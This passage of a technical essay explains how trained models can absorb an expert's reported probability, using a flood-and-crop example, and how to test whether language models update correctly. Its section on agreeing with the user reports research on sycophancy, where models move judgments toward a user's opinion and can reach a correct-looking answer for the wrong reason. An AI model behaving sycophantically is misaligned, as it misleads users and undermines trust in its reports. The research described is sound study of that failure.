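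A rule that guards against the worst case is also a poor substitute for a known prior. Given two reports of 30%, the third rule returns 0.27, because it uses 0.5 as the neutral starting point. Chen and colleagues find that a version that also uses the prior lowers the worst-case regret to 0.0228. The flood system has a prior, so it should start from 10% and roughly estimate how much of their evidence the hydrologists share. Its credence in a flood ranges from 0.30 if they share all of it to 0.62 if their evidence is independent, and its probability of crop failure ranges from 0.38 to 0.57. Asking the hydrologists which gauges and forecasts they used would probably narrow these ranges more than a better formula would.

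## Building the update into a trained model

The calculations so far assume that the flood system stores a table of probabilities. A trained network has none, so a developer who wants it to use the hydrologist's 30% must decide where to put the number. That choice largely determines whether the number acts as a constraint, as evidence or as one term in an average.

| Where the number goes | How it acts | Does rigidity hold? |
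|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Evidence, or a constraint if the model follows an instruction to adopt it | Only if separate code does the arithmetic |
| A training label | One term in an average | Not in general |
| A constraint on what the model generates | Constraint | Yes in the exact solution, roughly after training |
| The labels of a Bayesian neural network | Constraint or average, depending on the algorithm | Yes for the exact rule, no for the faster algorithm |
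| An attributed statement in the training data | Evidence | Only where the flood screens off everything else from the report |

### In the prompt

A language model computes the probability of each next token given all the text before it. Adding "A hydrologist puts the chance of a flood this year at 30%" to the prompt therefore conditions the model on that text. In principle this is the supra-Bayesian method, with likelihoods derived from how passages quoting such forecasts tend to continue. Those likelihoods may be badly skewed, because people probably write about a hydrologist's forecast more often when the river then floods.

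A developer can instead tell the model to take 30% as the probability of a flood. This constrains the model's answers if it follows the instruction, but nothing in the network enforces that number or keeps the probability of crop failure given a flood at 0.80. Mentioning a worried hydrologist might shift the model's answers towards a wetter spring or a deeper flood, and whether that shift is right depends on the hydrologist's reasons.

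Leaving the arithmetic to ordinary code is safer. The program asks the model how likely the crop is to fail with and without a flood, in a conversation that doesn't mention the hydrologist. If the answers are 0.80 and 0.20, the program combines them with the hydrologist's 0.30 probability of a flood and gets 0.38. This guarantees rigidity, because the hydrologist's number can't change the model's two answers. If the hydrologist's reasons might be relevant to the crop, the program can show them to the model before asking the same two questions.

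A prompt doesn't change the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The developer can therefore withdraw a report completely by deleting it from the prompt and starting a new conversation. But the report has no effect on conversations whose prompts don't include it.

### As a training label

To make the change last, the developer can train the network on the forecast as a soft label, which is a target between 0 and 1, such as 0.30, used in place of a recorded outcome of 0 or 1. If the network outputs q and the target is x, the log loss is −x ln q − (1 − x) ln(1 − q).

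Now suppose n experts give labels x₁, …, xₙ for the same flood. If x̄ is their arithmetic mean, the total loss is

−n [x̄ ln q + (1 − x̄) ln(1 − q)].

The loss now depends on the labels only through their mean, x̄. Setting the derivative to zero gives x̄/q = (1 − x̄)/(1 − q), so the loss is lowest at q = x̄. Labels of 30% and 60% therefore train the network towards 45%, but if the two hydrologists had independent evidence, the right answer would be 85%. The developer has chosen linear pooling with equal weights, perhaps without noticing, because the word "pooling" doesn't appear in the training code.

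The form of the loss determines how training pools the experts' probabilities. If the developer reverses the KL divergence, so that it averages the logarithms using the network's probabilities instead of the experts', the minimum moves to the normalized geometric average. For 30% and 60% that is 44% instead of 45%, so the change matters little here.

How often a forecast appears matters more. If three news articles repeat the hydrologist's 30% and one reports a rival's 60%, the mean of the four labels is 37.5%. Recorded outcomes enter the same average. Suppose the training data include 20 years that the network cannot distinguish from this one, and the river flooded in two of them. Adding one label of 0.30 raises the best output from 0.10 to 2.3/21, or 0.11. The hydrologist's forecast counts for only as much as one more year of data, even though it may rest on decades of records.

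### How much trust a training step expresses

Developers rarely train until the loss reaches its minimum, so the network's output usually ends up somewhere between its old value and the label. Richardson interprets how far the output moves as the degree of trust in the example. A single training step corresponds to little trust, and more steps on the same example correspond to more trust. The learning rate, which controls the size of each step, sets the same default trust for every example. Duplicating an example in the data raises the trust in that example.

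If each pass over the hydrologist's label closes a tenth of the remaining gap, seven passes take the system from 0.10 to 0.20, and 22 passes take it to 0.28. The number of passes sets the weight given to the hydrologist's estimate, about half after seven passes and nine-tenths after 22. The developer probably chose that number for reasons unrelated to how much trust the hydrologist deserved.

Richardson separates trust in a statement from the probability it states, and different combinations of the two can produce the same credence. A fully trusted report of "30%" takes the flood system to 0.30 for a flood and 0.38 for crop failure. The system reaches the same credences if a stranger says "It will flood" and it gives this a trust of 0.22, because it then mixes 78% of its old table with 22% of the table it would have if it were certain of a flood. Hearing "30%" again changes nothing, but hearing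 "It will flood" again with the same trust raises the credence in a flood to 0.46. If a log stores only the resulting 0.30, a developer cannot tell from it which effect a repeated message would have.

In some settings there is a formula for the right amount of trust. The Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity with noisy sensors, moves its estimate towards each new reading by a fraction σ²/(σ² + r²), where σ² is the variance of the current estimate and r² is the variance of the sensor's error. If the system estimates the river's level at 2.0 metres, the variance of that estimate is four times that of the gauge's error, and the gauge reads 3.0 metres, the new estimate is 2.8 metres. Richardson doesn't think accuracy always determines how much trust to give. A company that wants fairer hiring might give little trust to records of its past decisions, however accurate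 they are. Richardson leaves open the general question of how much to trust an observation. For a hydrologist with a track record, the likelihoods estimated from past forecasts are a better guide than a learning rate.

### Why training on the flood changes beliefs about the crop

Rigidity requires that training on the flood leave the probability of crop failure given a flood at 0.80. Ordinary training can change that probability even if the model is just the four-cell table.

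Suppose the system stores a number called a logit for each cell. It turns the logits into probabilities by taking their exponentials and rescaling them to sum to 1. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly changes the logits in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For a flood label of 0.30, each step raises the logit of a flood cell by

step size × (0.30 − P(F)) × the cell's share of the flood row.

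"Flood, crop fails" has a share of 0.80 and "flood, crop survives" has 0.20, so the first logit rises four times as fast as the second. Under Jeffrey's rule, both would rise by the same amount, which leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. In the "no flood" row, the logits fall in proportion to their shares, so "no flood, crop survives" falls fastest because it has the largest share.

If the steps are very small and training stops when the flood reaches 0.30, the system ends up here:

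| | Before | Jeffrey's rule | Gradient descent on the logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a flood | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Crop failure if there is a flood | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Crop failure if there is no flood | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Probability of crop failure | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.47 |

The label contained no information about crops, yet it moved both conditional probabilities. This error arises because gradient descent measures the length of a step by the change in the logits. Richardson instead uses the Fisher information metric, which depends on the probabilities and not on how the system stores them. Steps that follow this metric, called natural gradient steps, multiply all the cells in a row by the same factor. On a full table, they reproduce Jeffrey's rule. Developers can only approximate these steps for a large network.

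A network adds a second problem, because it answers different questions with the same weights. Suppose its last layer turns each question into a list of features and computes the log-odds of "yes" as a weighted sum of them. Training on "Will the river flood?" changes the weights of that question's features, which also changes the answer to any question that shares some of them, such as "If the river floods, will the crop fail?" If the overlap moves the log-odds of every crop question 0.3 times as far as those of the flood question, the conditional probabilities rise to 0.86 and 0.27, which together imply a 0.45 chance of crop failure. The network's direct answer for that chance would be 0.35, so training on one number has made its answers incoherent as well as wrong.

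The developer can limit the damage by computing the Jeffrey table outside the network and training on all of it at once, with labels of 0.30 for the flood, 0.80 and 0.20 for the conditional questions, and 0.38 for crop failure. This protects only the propositions in the table. A language model can also answer questions about the price of wheat, the state of the roads and the next election, and nobody can list every answer that training on the flood label should leave unchanged.

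### Constraining what the model generates

A generative model produces whole outputs, such as texts, images or simulated years. If 10% of the years it simulates contain a flood and the developer wants 30%, the developer can look for the model with that flood rate that is closest to the original in KL divergence. By the KL argument for Jeffrey's rule, that model is the Jeffrey update of the original.

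Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, applied this idea to language models. Let a(x) be the original model's probability for an output x, and let φ(x) be 1 if x has the feature of interest and 0 otherwise. The closest model that gives the feature its target frequency has the form

p(x) ∝ a(x) e^(λφ(x)),

where the symbol ∝ means that the probabilities still have to be rescaled to sum to 1. In the flood example e^λ is 27/7, or 3.86, the factor by which the odds of a flood must change. Every flood year gains the same factor, so floods that ruin the crop stay four times as common as floods that spare it.

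The formula has one factor for each target. For the hydrologist's and the agronomist's numbers, it gives the distribution that iterative proportional fitting would reach. With several targets, conditional probabilities can change, as they did in that example.

Calculating the factor is easy. The developer generates 1,000 years, of which about 100 have floods, and finds the weight on flood years that makes the weighted frequency 0.30. Building a model that generates years at the new frequency is harder. Khalifa and colleagues trained a second network to imitate the reweighted outputs, and it fell short when the target required a large increase. Their starting model, a version of GPT-2 trained on Wikipedia biographies, wrote about women 7.4% of the time, and the trained model reached about 36% against a target of 50%. With four targets at once, biographies of scientists rose from 1.5% to 20%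 against a target of 40%, while those of business people came within one percentage point of their 10% target.

*Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints* (Smith, Diamant and Trippe, 2025) describes two ways to train the model, each with its own loss. One estimates the factor first and then trains the model towards the reweighted distribution. The other skips that estimate and minimises the squared distance from the target frequency plus λ times the KL divergence from the original model, where λ is now a setting the developer chooses. The penalty leaves the model short of its target. In the flood example, λ = 0.1 gives a flood frequency of 0.246 and λ = 0.01 gives 0.293. The ideal solution still raises all flood years by the same factor, so rigidity holds even though the update is incomplete.

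Smith and colleagues tested both methods on Gemma-2-9B-IT, a language model with nine billion parameters. Only 18% of the original model's children's stories about a lawyer had a female lawyer. The researchers set a target of equal numbers of men and women for each of several professions. The penalty method left less than a third of the imbalance that Khalifa and colleagues' algorithm left, though it moved the model further from the original. Of six professions they had not trained on, four became more balanced and two became less balanced. An exact solution would not have changed the outputs for other prompts, so these changes are side effects of shared weights.

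Rare events are difficult because the model seldom generates them during training. In a simulated test, Smith and colleagues tried to halve the frequency of a rare outcome using batches of 100 samples. Training removed 80 to 90% of the error when the outcome's frequency was 1 in 100, but only about half when it was 1 in 1,000. A system used to predict once-in-a-millennium floods would need much larger batches.

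A developer who only needs samples can skip training. The program runs the original generator, keeps every year with a flood and keeps each other year with probability 7/27. Out of 1,000 years, this leaves about 100 with floods and 233 without, which gives the 30% flood frequency and leaves all the conditional probabilities unchanged. The method discards about two thirds of the samples.

How often a language model writes about an event can differ from the probability it assigns to that event. A weather simulator that floods the river in 30% of its runs represents a 30% risk, but a language model that puts a flood in 30% of its stories may still answer "10%" when a user asks about the river. In both experiments with language models, the researchers set target frequencies for the text and did not try to change the probability a model gives for an event.

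### Uncertain labels in a Bayesian neural network

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over many settings of its weights, where an ordinary network has only one setting, and it updates that distribution on the training data. Yu extends Jeffrey's rule to such networks by treating each possible set of true labels as a member of a partition. The developer trains a network on each set, then averages the networks' predictions, weighting each prediction by the probability of its label set. With 100 uncertain yes-or-no labels there are 2^100 sets, so Yu's first algorithm draws a few sets at random and trains one network on each. His second algorithm, called Jeffrey's by Backprop, trains a single network on the average log-likelihood of the labels.

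The two algorithms approximate different things. Suppose the system is unsure whether a river is quiet, with a 5% annual flood risk, or wild, with a 55% risk. It gives "wild" a probability of 0.10, so its overall estimate of the flood risk is 10%. A flood this year would raise the probability of "wild" to 0.55, and a year without one would lower it to 0.05. If the hydrologist puts this year's flood risk at 30%, Jeffrey's rule raises the probability of "wild" to 0.30 × 0.55 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.20, while averaging the log-likelihoods raises it to 0.12.

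In the terms used for combining several experts' probabilities, Jeffrey's rule takes an arithmetic average of the two possible posteriors, and the faster single-network algorithm takes a geometric one. The choice affects later forecasts, with next year's flood risk at 15% under Jeffrey's rule and 11% under the single-network algorithm. Yu describes the second objective as "in the spirit of" Jeffrey's rule, which seems fair as long as nobody relies on it for rigidity.

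Yu tested both algorithms on photographs that several people had labelled, using the share of votes for each label as its probability. On 2,688 outdoor scenes, both were about 71% accurate, against 64% for a network trained only on the most popular label. On 10,000 small images, the sampling algorithm halved the log loss, but an ordinary ensemble of three networks trained on the most popular labels did almost as well, so much of the benefit came from averaging several networks and not from Jeffrey's rule. Vote shares are already averages of opinions, so the pooling happened before either algorithm started.

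### Averaging before or after dividing

A network can also receive an uncertain input after training, when the order of two arithmetic operations can determine whether the input acts as a constraint or as evidence. Spyra (2026) proves this in *Evidence or Marginal?* for networks whose units store the joint distribution of their inputs and output. The flood table is a small example, in which the system receives probabilities of 0.30 for a flood and 0.70 for no flood and must compute the probability of crop failure.

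It can divide first, which gives the conditional probabilities 0.80 and 0.20, and then average them with weights of 0.30 and 0.70 to get 0.38. Or it can average the joint probabilities and the row totals separately, and then divide:

(0.30 × 0.08 + 0.70 × 0.18) / (0.30 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.90) = 0.15/0.66 = 0.23.

Dividing first gives Jeffrey's rule, and dividing last gives Pearl's, with 0.30 and 0.70 as likelihoods. Dividing last therefore repeats the mistake of the programmer who entered a final probability in the wrong place. Pearl's formula takes less computation in the networks Spyra studies, and earlier work had presented it as an approximation to Jeffrey's. Spyra shows that each formula is the exact answer to a different question. The same applies to any classifier that averages unscaled scores before rescaling them to sum to 1.

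Dividing last is right when an input is missing. If a sensor fails and the program fills the gap with 0.50 for a flood and 0.50 for no flood, dividing last returns 0.26, the system's earlier belief about the crop. Dividing first returns 0.50, as if there were evidence that floods happen every other year. But if one part of a network passes a finished forecast to the next, that forecast already includes the base rate, so dividing last would count it twice.

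In a small test with two inputs, each formula was more accurate in the situation it fits. The advantage disappeared in larger networks that stored only pairwise relationships, because their other errors were bigger. Spyra reached this interpretation after running the main study, whose planned tests did not cover it.

### Recording who said it

All of these methods except the prompt discard the hydrologist's name. The alternative is to train the model on the sentence "The hydrologist said 30%" and let it learn how reliable such statements are.

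Ordinary training already teaches models, to a small degree, to rely more on reliable sources. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) trained a language model on questions about famous people, with each name replaced by a random string. Other training examples stated which string stood for whom, and each began with one of two tags. Statements with one tag always agreed with the answers to the questions, and statements with the other never did. The researchers then trained the model on new statements, some with each tag, and no questions. In tests, the model made more use of the new statements whose tag had been reliable.

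The separation was far from complete. False statements in the first stage slightly lowered the model's accuracy, so it had absorbed some of them even though the questions contradicted them. In one test, statements with a tag the model had never seen influenced it more than those from the proven source, and the researchers could not explain why. The effect also depended on word order and appeared only in models with at least a billion parameters. A developer therefore can't count on ordinary training to make a model distinguish what the hydrologist said from what is true.

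The Scientist AI, a design from LawZero, the nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, explicitly separates facts from claims in its training data. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a process called contextualization, which rewrites all training data as two kinds of records. Direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven results become factual statements. Nearly everything else becomes a communication act, a record that a particular source said something at a particular time and place. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains that a contested claim therefore enters the data only as a fact about who said what.

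The hydrologist's forecast would become a record such as "On 3 March, hydrologist E stated that the chance of a flood this year is 30%". That record is true even if the forecast is poor. The claim inside it becomes a latent variable, which the system never observes and must infer. If the hydrologist also says that the levee is cracked, that claim becomes another latent variable. A component called the Explainer must include the claim among the possible explanations of the record, and the main network, called the Predictor, assigns the claim a probability. Training therefore gives the Predictor practice at estimating whether claims are true as well as whether people make them.

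*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson et al., 2026) illustrates the benefit with an internet full of text saying that the Earth is flat. Each copy makes an ordinary language model more likely to repeat the claim. In contextualized data, each copy is mainly evidence of what certain people say. The design thus avoids counting the hydrologist's number three times, provided the records show that all three news articles got it from the same person.

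The target of training is the Bayesian posterior. If P₀ is the prior and D is the whole set of contextualized records, the Predictor should end up with

P(F | D) = P₀(F | D),

and Bengio and colleagues require a training loss that reaches its minimum only there. This is the supra-Bayesian method on a very large scale, with likelihoods learned from the other records instead of supplied by a designer. Nothing imposes rigidity, so if the hydrologist says "30%" after wet springs, the posterior allows for the damage that wet springs do to crops without anyone having to choose a partition.

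A reported probability fits the design less easily than a plain claim does. Bengio and colleagues build everything from statements that are either true or false, such as "the river will flood this year." If a hydrologist says "the chance of a flood is 30%," it is less clear what would make that true, since another hydrologist with different data could reasonably say 10%. The useful latent variables are probably the flood itself and whatever the first hydrologist had observed, and the 30% is only evidence about them. If the rewriting process mistakenly recorded "the chance of a flood is 30%" as a factual statement, the system would treat the hydrologist's opinion as an established fact.

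That process doesn't exist yet. Bengio and colleagues specify contextualization "solely at the level of requirements", without a finished algorithm, and Fornasiere and colleagues describe the work as under way. The argument that the Predictor will be accurate also rests on several assumptions:

- The correct causal model of the world is among those the prior considers. The prior must also be neutral, which is a separate question.
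- The data eventually reveal everything about that model that observation can reveal, and nobody has selected them to mislead.
- Facts about the world explain what people say better than other statements do. Many people say that the levee is cracked because it is cracked, for example, and not because they copy one another.
- A question in factual form means to the Predictor what it means to the person asking, even on subjects where the training data contain almost nothing but communication acts.
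- With enough computation, the Predictor gets close to the posterior on nearly all the questions that users ask. Exact Bayesian inference on this scale is impossible.

The assumption about explanation seems the most doubtful for expert forecasts. Hydrologists read each other's reports, and a forecast may reflect professional habit as much as the state of the river. A good posterior would account for this, but only if the records contain enough outcomes to distinguish habit from knowledge. Bengio and colleagues present this assumption and the one about factual questions as premises to test in any working system. They suggest inspecting the Explainer's output and comparing the Predictor's answers to pairs of questions that differ only in form, such as whether the levee is cracked and whether the hydrologist would say it is.

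## Testing whether a trained model has updated correctly

A developer who has put the hydrologist's 30% into a trained model can test the result by asking the model for four probabilities before and after the change: the probability of a flood, of crop failure, of crop failure given a flood, and of crop failure given no flood. If the developer means the 30% as a fixed probability, the probability of crop failure should rise from 0.26 to 0.38, and the two conditional probabilities should stay at 0.80 and 0.20.

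### The procedure

The developer must first decide the correct answer. If the prompt gives only the hydrologist's 30% chance of a flood, the model might reasonably infer a wet spring, which would make 0.52 a better probability of crop failure than 0.38. The prompt should therefore include the hydrologist's reasons. If the reason is a cracked levee, 0.38 is nearly right. A developer who wants the model to treat the report as evidence must also supply likelihoods. With the 45% and 15% used earlier, the correct probabilities are 0.25 for a flood and 0.35 for crop failure.

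The next step is to ask each question many times, in a new conversation each time. If single answers have a standard deviation of 0.10, averaging 25 of them gives a standard error of 0.02, which is small enough to tell 0.26 from 0.38. The model also needs to answer in finer steps than tenths, because rounding to the nearest tenth would turn those two numbers into 0.3 and 0.4. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) lists stalling on round numbers and jumping to extremes among the faults to look for when models revise a probability.

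The developer then supplies the report and repeats the questions word for word. If the developer supplied the report through training, the second round should not mention the hydrologist. In a control run, the developer replaces the report with an unrelated passage that contains the number 30, and the model's answers should not change.

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) gets conditional probabilities in two ways. It assesses the conditional statement directly, and it also estimates the probability of every combination of the two propositions and divides. The two methods can give different answers if the model is incoherent.

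If the prompt contains all three starting numbers, the test checks little more than arithmetic. A harder test asks about a real river and uses the model's own probabilities as the starting numbers. If the model puts crop failure at 0.70 with a flood and 0.25 without one, it should reach 0.385 after experts report a 0.30 chance of flooding. The model's first answers may already be incoherent, so the developer should record how inconsistent they are and check whether the inconsistency grows after the report.

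| | Flood | Crop failure given a flood | Crop failure given no flood | Crop failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the report | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Correct update | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Ignores the report | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Copies the number and changes nothing else | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Moves the conditional probabilities too | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.29 | 0.47 |

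All four columns matter, because errors can cancel. Conditional probabilities of 0.66 and 0.26 also give 0.38 for crop failure.

Other failures show up only in further runs:

- **Order effects.** Two hydrologists with independent evidence say 30% and 5%. The model should reach about 0.17 in either order. If it ends at 0.05 in one order and 0.30 in the other, it is adopting whichever number came last.
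- **Equal trust in good and bad sources.** The same 30% comes from a gauge that engineers know to be broken. The flood should stay at 0.10.
- **Clamping.** After the hydrologist's report, an independent gauge with a likelihood ratio of 4 reads high. The flood should rise to 0.63, and a model that has clamped the number will stay at 0.30.

A tester can use a bet to check whether the update affects the model's decisions. The model gains two points if the crop fails and loses one point if it survives. The bet is worth taking if the probability of crop failure is above 1/3, so a model that has updated that probability to reflect the new flood risk should accept, while one that has only copied the flood number should refuse.

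### Whether linked beliefs move

Peter Hase and co-authors ran a strict version of this test in 2024. They trained a small language model on generated text about facts, for which they could calculate what an exact Bayesian reasoner would believe after reading a new sentence. They then edited the new sentence into the model's weights. The model assigned that sentence a high probability, but its probabilities for related sentences did not match the Bayesian reasoner's. This result is close to the case described in the "copies the number" row of the table.

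Other work on editing suggests the same. *Same Answer, Different Future* cites a 2024 finding by Cohen and colleagues that editing a fact in a model fails to update the facts that depend on it. It also cites a 2025 finding by Slocum and colleagues that how deeply a model holds an implanted fact depends on whether the fact came from a prompt, an edit or fine-tuning.

A model's stated estimate can also follow a probability in the prompt while its prediction of the same event barely changes, so a developer who checks only the stated estimate can miss the failure. *Same Answer, Different Future* tested this by telling Llama 3.1 8B a coin's probability of heads. The model's stated estimate followed the number. But for each 10-point difference in that number, the probability it gave to heads as the next outcome in a sequence changed by only 0.1 points, compared with 7.4 points after a written record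 of 64 tosses.

A trained model might also state the updated probability without using it in its decisions. Yamin and colleagues asked four models for the probability of a diagnosis and, in a separate conversation, for a decision to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. They used four medical tasks with 200 cases each. If the stated probability sums up everything the model is using, knowing the decision as well should not help predict the true diagnosis. It did help in all 16 pairings of model and task, cutting the prediction error by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout and by 5 or 6% for the two GPT-5 settings and DeepSeek-R1.

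The same study included a coherence check similar to the flood test. The researchers asked models for a patient's risk, then for the probability of each possible value of another attribute and the patient's risk given that value. The average of those risks, weighted by the probabilities, should equal the first answer. The models' errors were typically much larger than those of a simple statistical model trained on the true frequencies. Models that did well on decisions did not necessarily do well on this check, so the bet on the crop can't replace asking for the four probabilities.

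Models update much more reliably when they reason in writing before answering. *From Prompts to Posteriors* found that without such reasoning, models did not reliably compute even simple posteriors. The developer should test the system in the mode in which it will run, since a model that passes with reasoning on may fail when someone turns it off to save money.

### How firmly the model holds the number

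The gauge reading in the clamping test measures how much new evidence it takes to move the model off the hydrologist's 30%. *Same Answer, Different Future* measures this in coin tosses. An ideal observer who has seen 64 tosses should give them the weight of 64 tosses when new evidence arrives. Nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters gave a written record of 64 tosses the weight of between 20 and 53. They gave a summary of the totals, which contains the same evidence, the weight of between 9 and 151. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest.

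For outside probabilities, the most useful comparison is between two wordings. In some prompts, the researchers told the model that a source reports a probability and that 95% or 55% of the source's past reports had been judged accurate. In others, they instructed the model to assume the probability. They then showed it 16 new tosses and asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred. None of the six models tested this way revised an instructed probability. Five revised a reported one, giving it as much weight as anywhere from 11 to 288 tosses. So the wording determines, at least roughly, whether models treat the probability as a constraint or as evidence. Only Qwen3-32B both discounted the report at the start and dropped it when the tosses contradicted it.

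However, the separation depends on the question. When the researchers asked for the probability of heads on the next toss, which has the same correct answer, four of the six models also revised the instructed probability. A developer who relies on the word "assume" to keep the probability of a flood at 0.30 should test that wording with every form of question users will ask.

Written reasoning helped here as well. When three of the open models wrote out the counts before answering, they gave 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67, whether the tosses were presented as a record or a summary. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave the tosses a weight close to 64 in both forms, while GPT-6 Sol gave a summary 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight it gave the record.

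### Good and bad sources

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, added a line such as "A professor thinks the answer is (X)" to multiple-choice exam questions, and in other runs replaced the professor with "my friend" or "my dog". They tested three small models, with roughly two to three billion parameters, on 800 questions each. They sampled up to 500 answers to each prompt to measure how far each hint shifted the model's log-odds for the suggested answer.

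The professor had the most influence, and the friend and the dog were almost exactly equal. In two of the models, Qwen and Gemma, the dog's opinion raised the log-odds by 2 or more on average. A shift of 2 would raise the flood system's probability from 0.10 to 0.45.

The researchers also stated how accurate the source was, so the correct Bayesian update can be calculated. Suppose a predictor names the right option out of four with probability r and otherwise picks one of the wrong ones at random. It names any particular wrong option with probability (1 − r)/3, so a hint naming X has a likelihood ratio of 3r/(1 − r). At r = 25% the ratio is 1 and the hint should have no effect. Below 25%, the hint should count against X. Both models still moved towards X when the stated accuracy was 25%, and even when the prompt said the predictor was never right. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95%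 should have increased the shift towards X by 5.89 in log-odds, but the increase was only 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma. A hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still had a positive effect of about 0.44.

The hints left the relative probabilities of the other answers almost unchanged, as Jeffrey's rule requires when the partition is "X" and "not X". These models came close to rigidity among the answer options but got the new probability of X badly wrong. The four-column test would miss that error unless the developer also varied the source.

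Asking a model which hydrologist is more reliable doesn't test whether it will rely on that hydrologist more. Small models may fail to identify who is speaking, but *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) suggests that even models that can identify the more reliable source may give its record little weight. Three Qwen models with 27 billion parameters identified the source with the better record 99 to 100% of the time, yet swapping the two sources' records changed the models' choices by only 0 to 4 percentage points. Other models that were just as good at identifying the better source responded much more strongly to the swap.

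How much a model should rely on a source also depends on what the model already knows. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a source of fixed reliability could help a model on questions where it was weak and harm it where it was strong. Deciding how much to defer based on the source alone was not optimal for any of the nine models. The test should therefore include both rivers the flood system has good data for and rivers it knows little about, and the system should update less on the rivers it has good data for.

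### Agreeing with the user

If the user who enters an expert's 30% estimate also seems to believe it, the model may move toward 30% just to agree with the user. Researchers call excessive agreement with users sycophancy. Sycophancy is hard to distinguish from learning because a user's opinion can be good evidence.

*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) measures how much extra weight a model gives an opinion because it is the user's. Models judged how a conversation would end, whether an act was moral and whether a behaviour was culturally acceptable. The prompt either mentioned no opinion, attributed one to a named third party, or attributed the same opinion to the user. The extra weight is the difference between the model's judgments in the last two conditions. On the log-odds scale, it ranged from 0.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.16 for Llama 3.2 1B. If a model initially gave a flood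 a probability of 0.10, a shift of 0.07 would raise it to 0.11, and a shift of 1.16 would raise it to 0.26.

Atwell and colleagues also asked each model for a prior, the probability of some evidence if the outcome happens and if it doesn't, and a posterior. They then compared that posterior with the one Bayes' rule gives from the model's other answers. With no user opinion in the prompt, the typical error was 20 percentage points for GPT-4o mini and 45 for Mistral 7B. Adding the user's opinion increased the error when the model had overreacted to the evidence and mostly reduced it when the model had underreacted.

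That second result means a model can pass the flood test for the wrong reason. It could move only to 0.20 on a trusted hydrologist's word, then add another 0.10 because the user seems worried, and reach the correct 0.30. Attributing the forecast to the hydrologist, to a stranger and to the user in separate runs would reveal the error. The Bayesian benchmark should also include the hydrologist's report. *BASIL* leaves the opinion itself out of the calculation, which is suitable only when the opinion comes from an uninformed user.

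Training a model to be less sycophantic can also change how it responds to sources other than the user. After Atwell and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on its most Bayesian answers, the extra effect of the user fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but a third party's opinion, which had had almost no effect, now shifted the log-odds by 0.66. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports, by contrast, that reducing sycophancy made models less responsive to context in general. Either change could stop a model from using the hydrologist's number properly, so the developer should repeat the whole test after such training.

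### Models that see human forecasts

In 2024, Philipp Schoenegger and co-authors showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the median forecast of a human crowd and let them revise their own forecasts. The models became 17 to 28% more accurate, but averaging each model's original forecast with the human median was more accurate still. A model that sees the median also determines how much weight to give it, and these two models weighted it less well than a plain average did.

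Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, collected 1,613 pairs of a forecasting question and a later news item. They compared the change in each model's forecast with the change in the human crowd's. The models, all with eight billion parameters or fewer, often changed their forecasts in the right direction but by much too little. Giving them the earlier human forecast did not measurably help.

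Telling a model how to use a probability seems to matter more than supplying the number alone. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) used prediction markets on which words people will say in public. Adding the market price to the prompt without comment gave worse forecasts than the price itself. Telling the model to treat the price as a prior and update it on the other evidence worked better, particularly when the price was neither very high nor very low. Combining the resulting forecast with the market price gave better forecasts than the price alone.

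On ForecastBench, a benchmark that gives models the market price for some questions, copying that price is hard to beat. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) calls the price the most powerful single input for those questions. In *The Copier Line* (2026), the pseudonymous author Dominus checked the 527 forecasters on the leaderboard in August 2026 and found that 442 had scored worse than they would have by copying the price they were given. None had clearly beaten the price once Dominus allowed for the number of tests.

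### When an outside number still adds accuracy

As models become better forecasters, a developer may wonder whether to ask people at all. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. On questions from May to August 2026, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found this lead far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). It had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Individual professionals still took the top four places, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so the near-tie depends on picking the best bots.

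In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute came to a similar conclusion in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. ForecastBench's market questions are weak evidence of parity, since a model can do well on them by repeating what a human crowd already thinks. The Metaculus result doesn't rely on ForecastBench.

Two equally good forecasters can still improve on each other if they make different mistakes. Call a forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0) its error, and let A and B be the Brier scores of the model and the outside source. If K is the average product of their errors, a blend with weight w on the model has the score

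w²A + (1 − w)²B + 2w(1 − w)K.

Mixing a little of the model's forecast into the outside forecast lowers the score only if K is below B, and mixing a little of the outside forecast into the model's lowers it only if K is below A. If A and B are both 0.15 and K is 0.12, an equal blend scores 0.135.

*ForecastGym* (2026) reports scores that fail the first condition. On the last forecast for each question, the average of four models scored 0.219 and the market 0.176. An equal blend scored 0.189, and a blend with a weight of 0.2 on the models scored 0.179. The equal blend's score implies that K was about 0.18, slightly above the market's own score, so giving the models any weight made the forecast worse than the market's alone. Blending in the market's forecast did, however, greatly improve on the models' own score.

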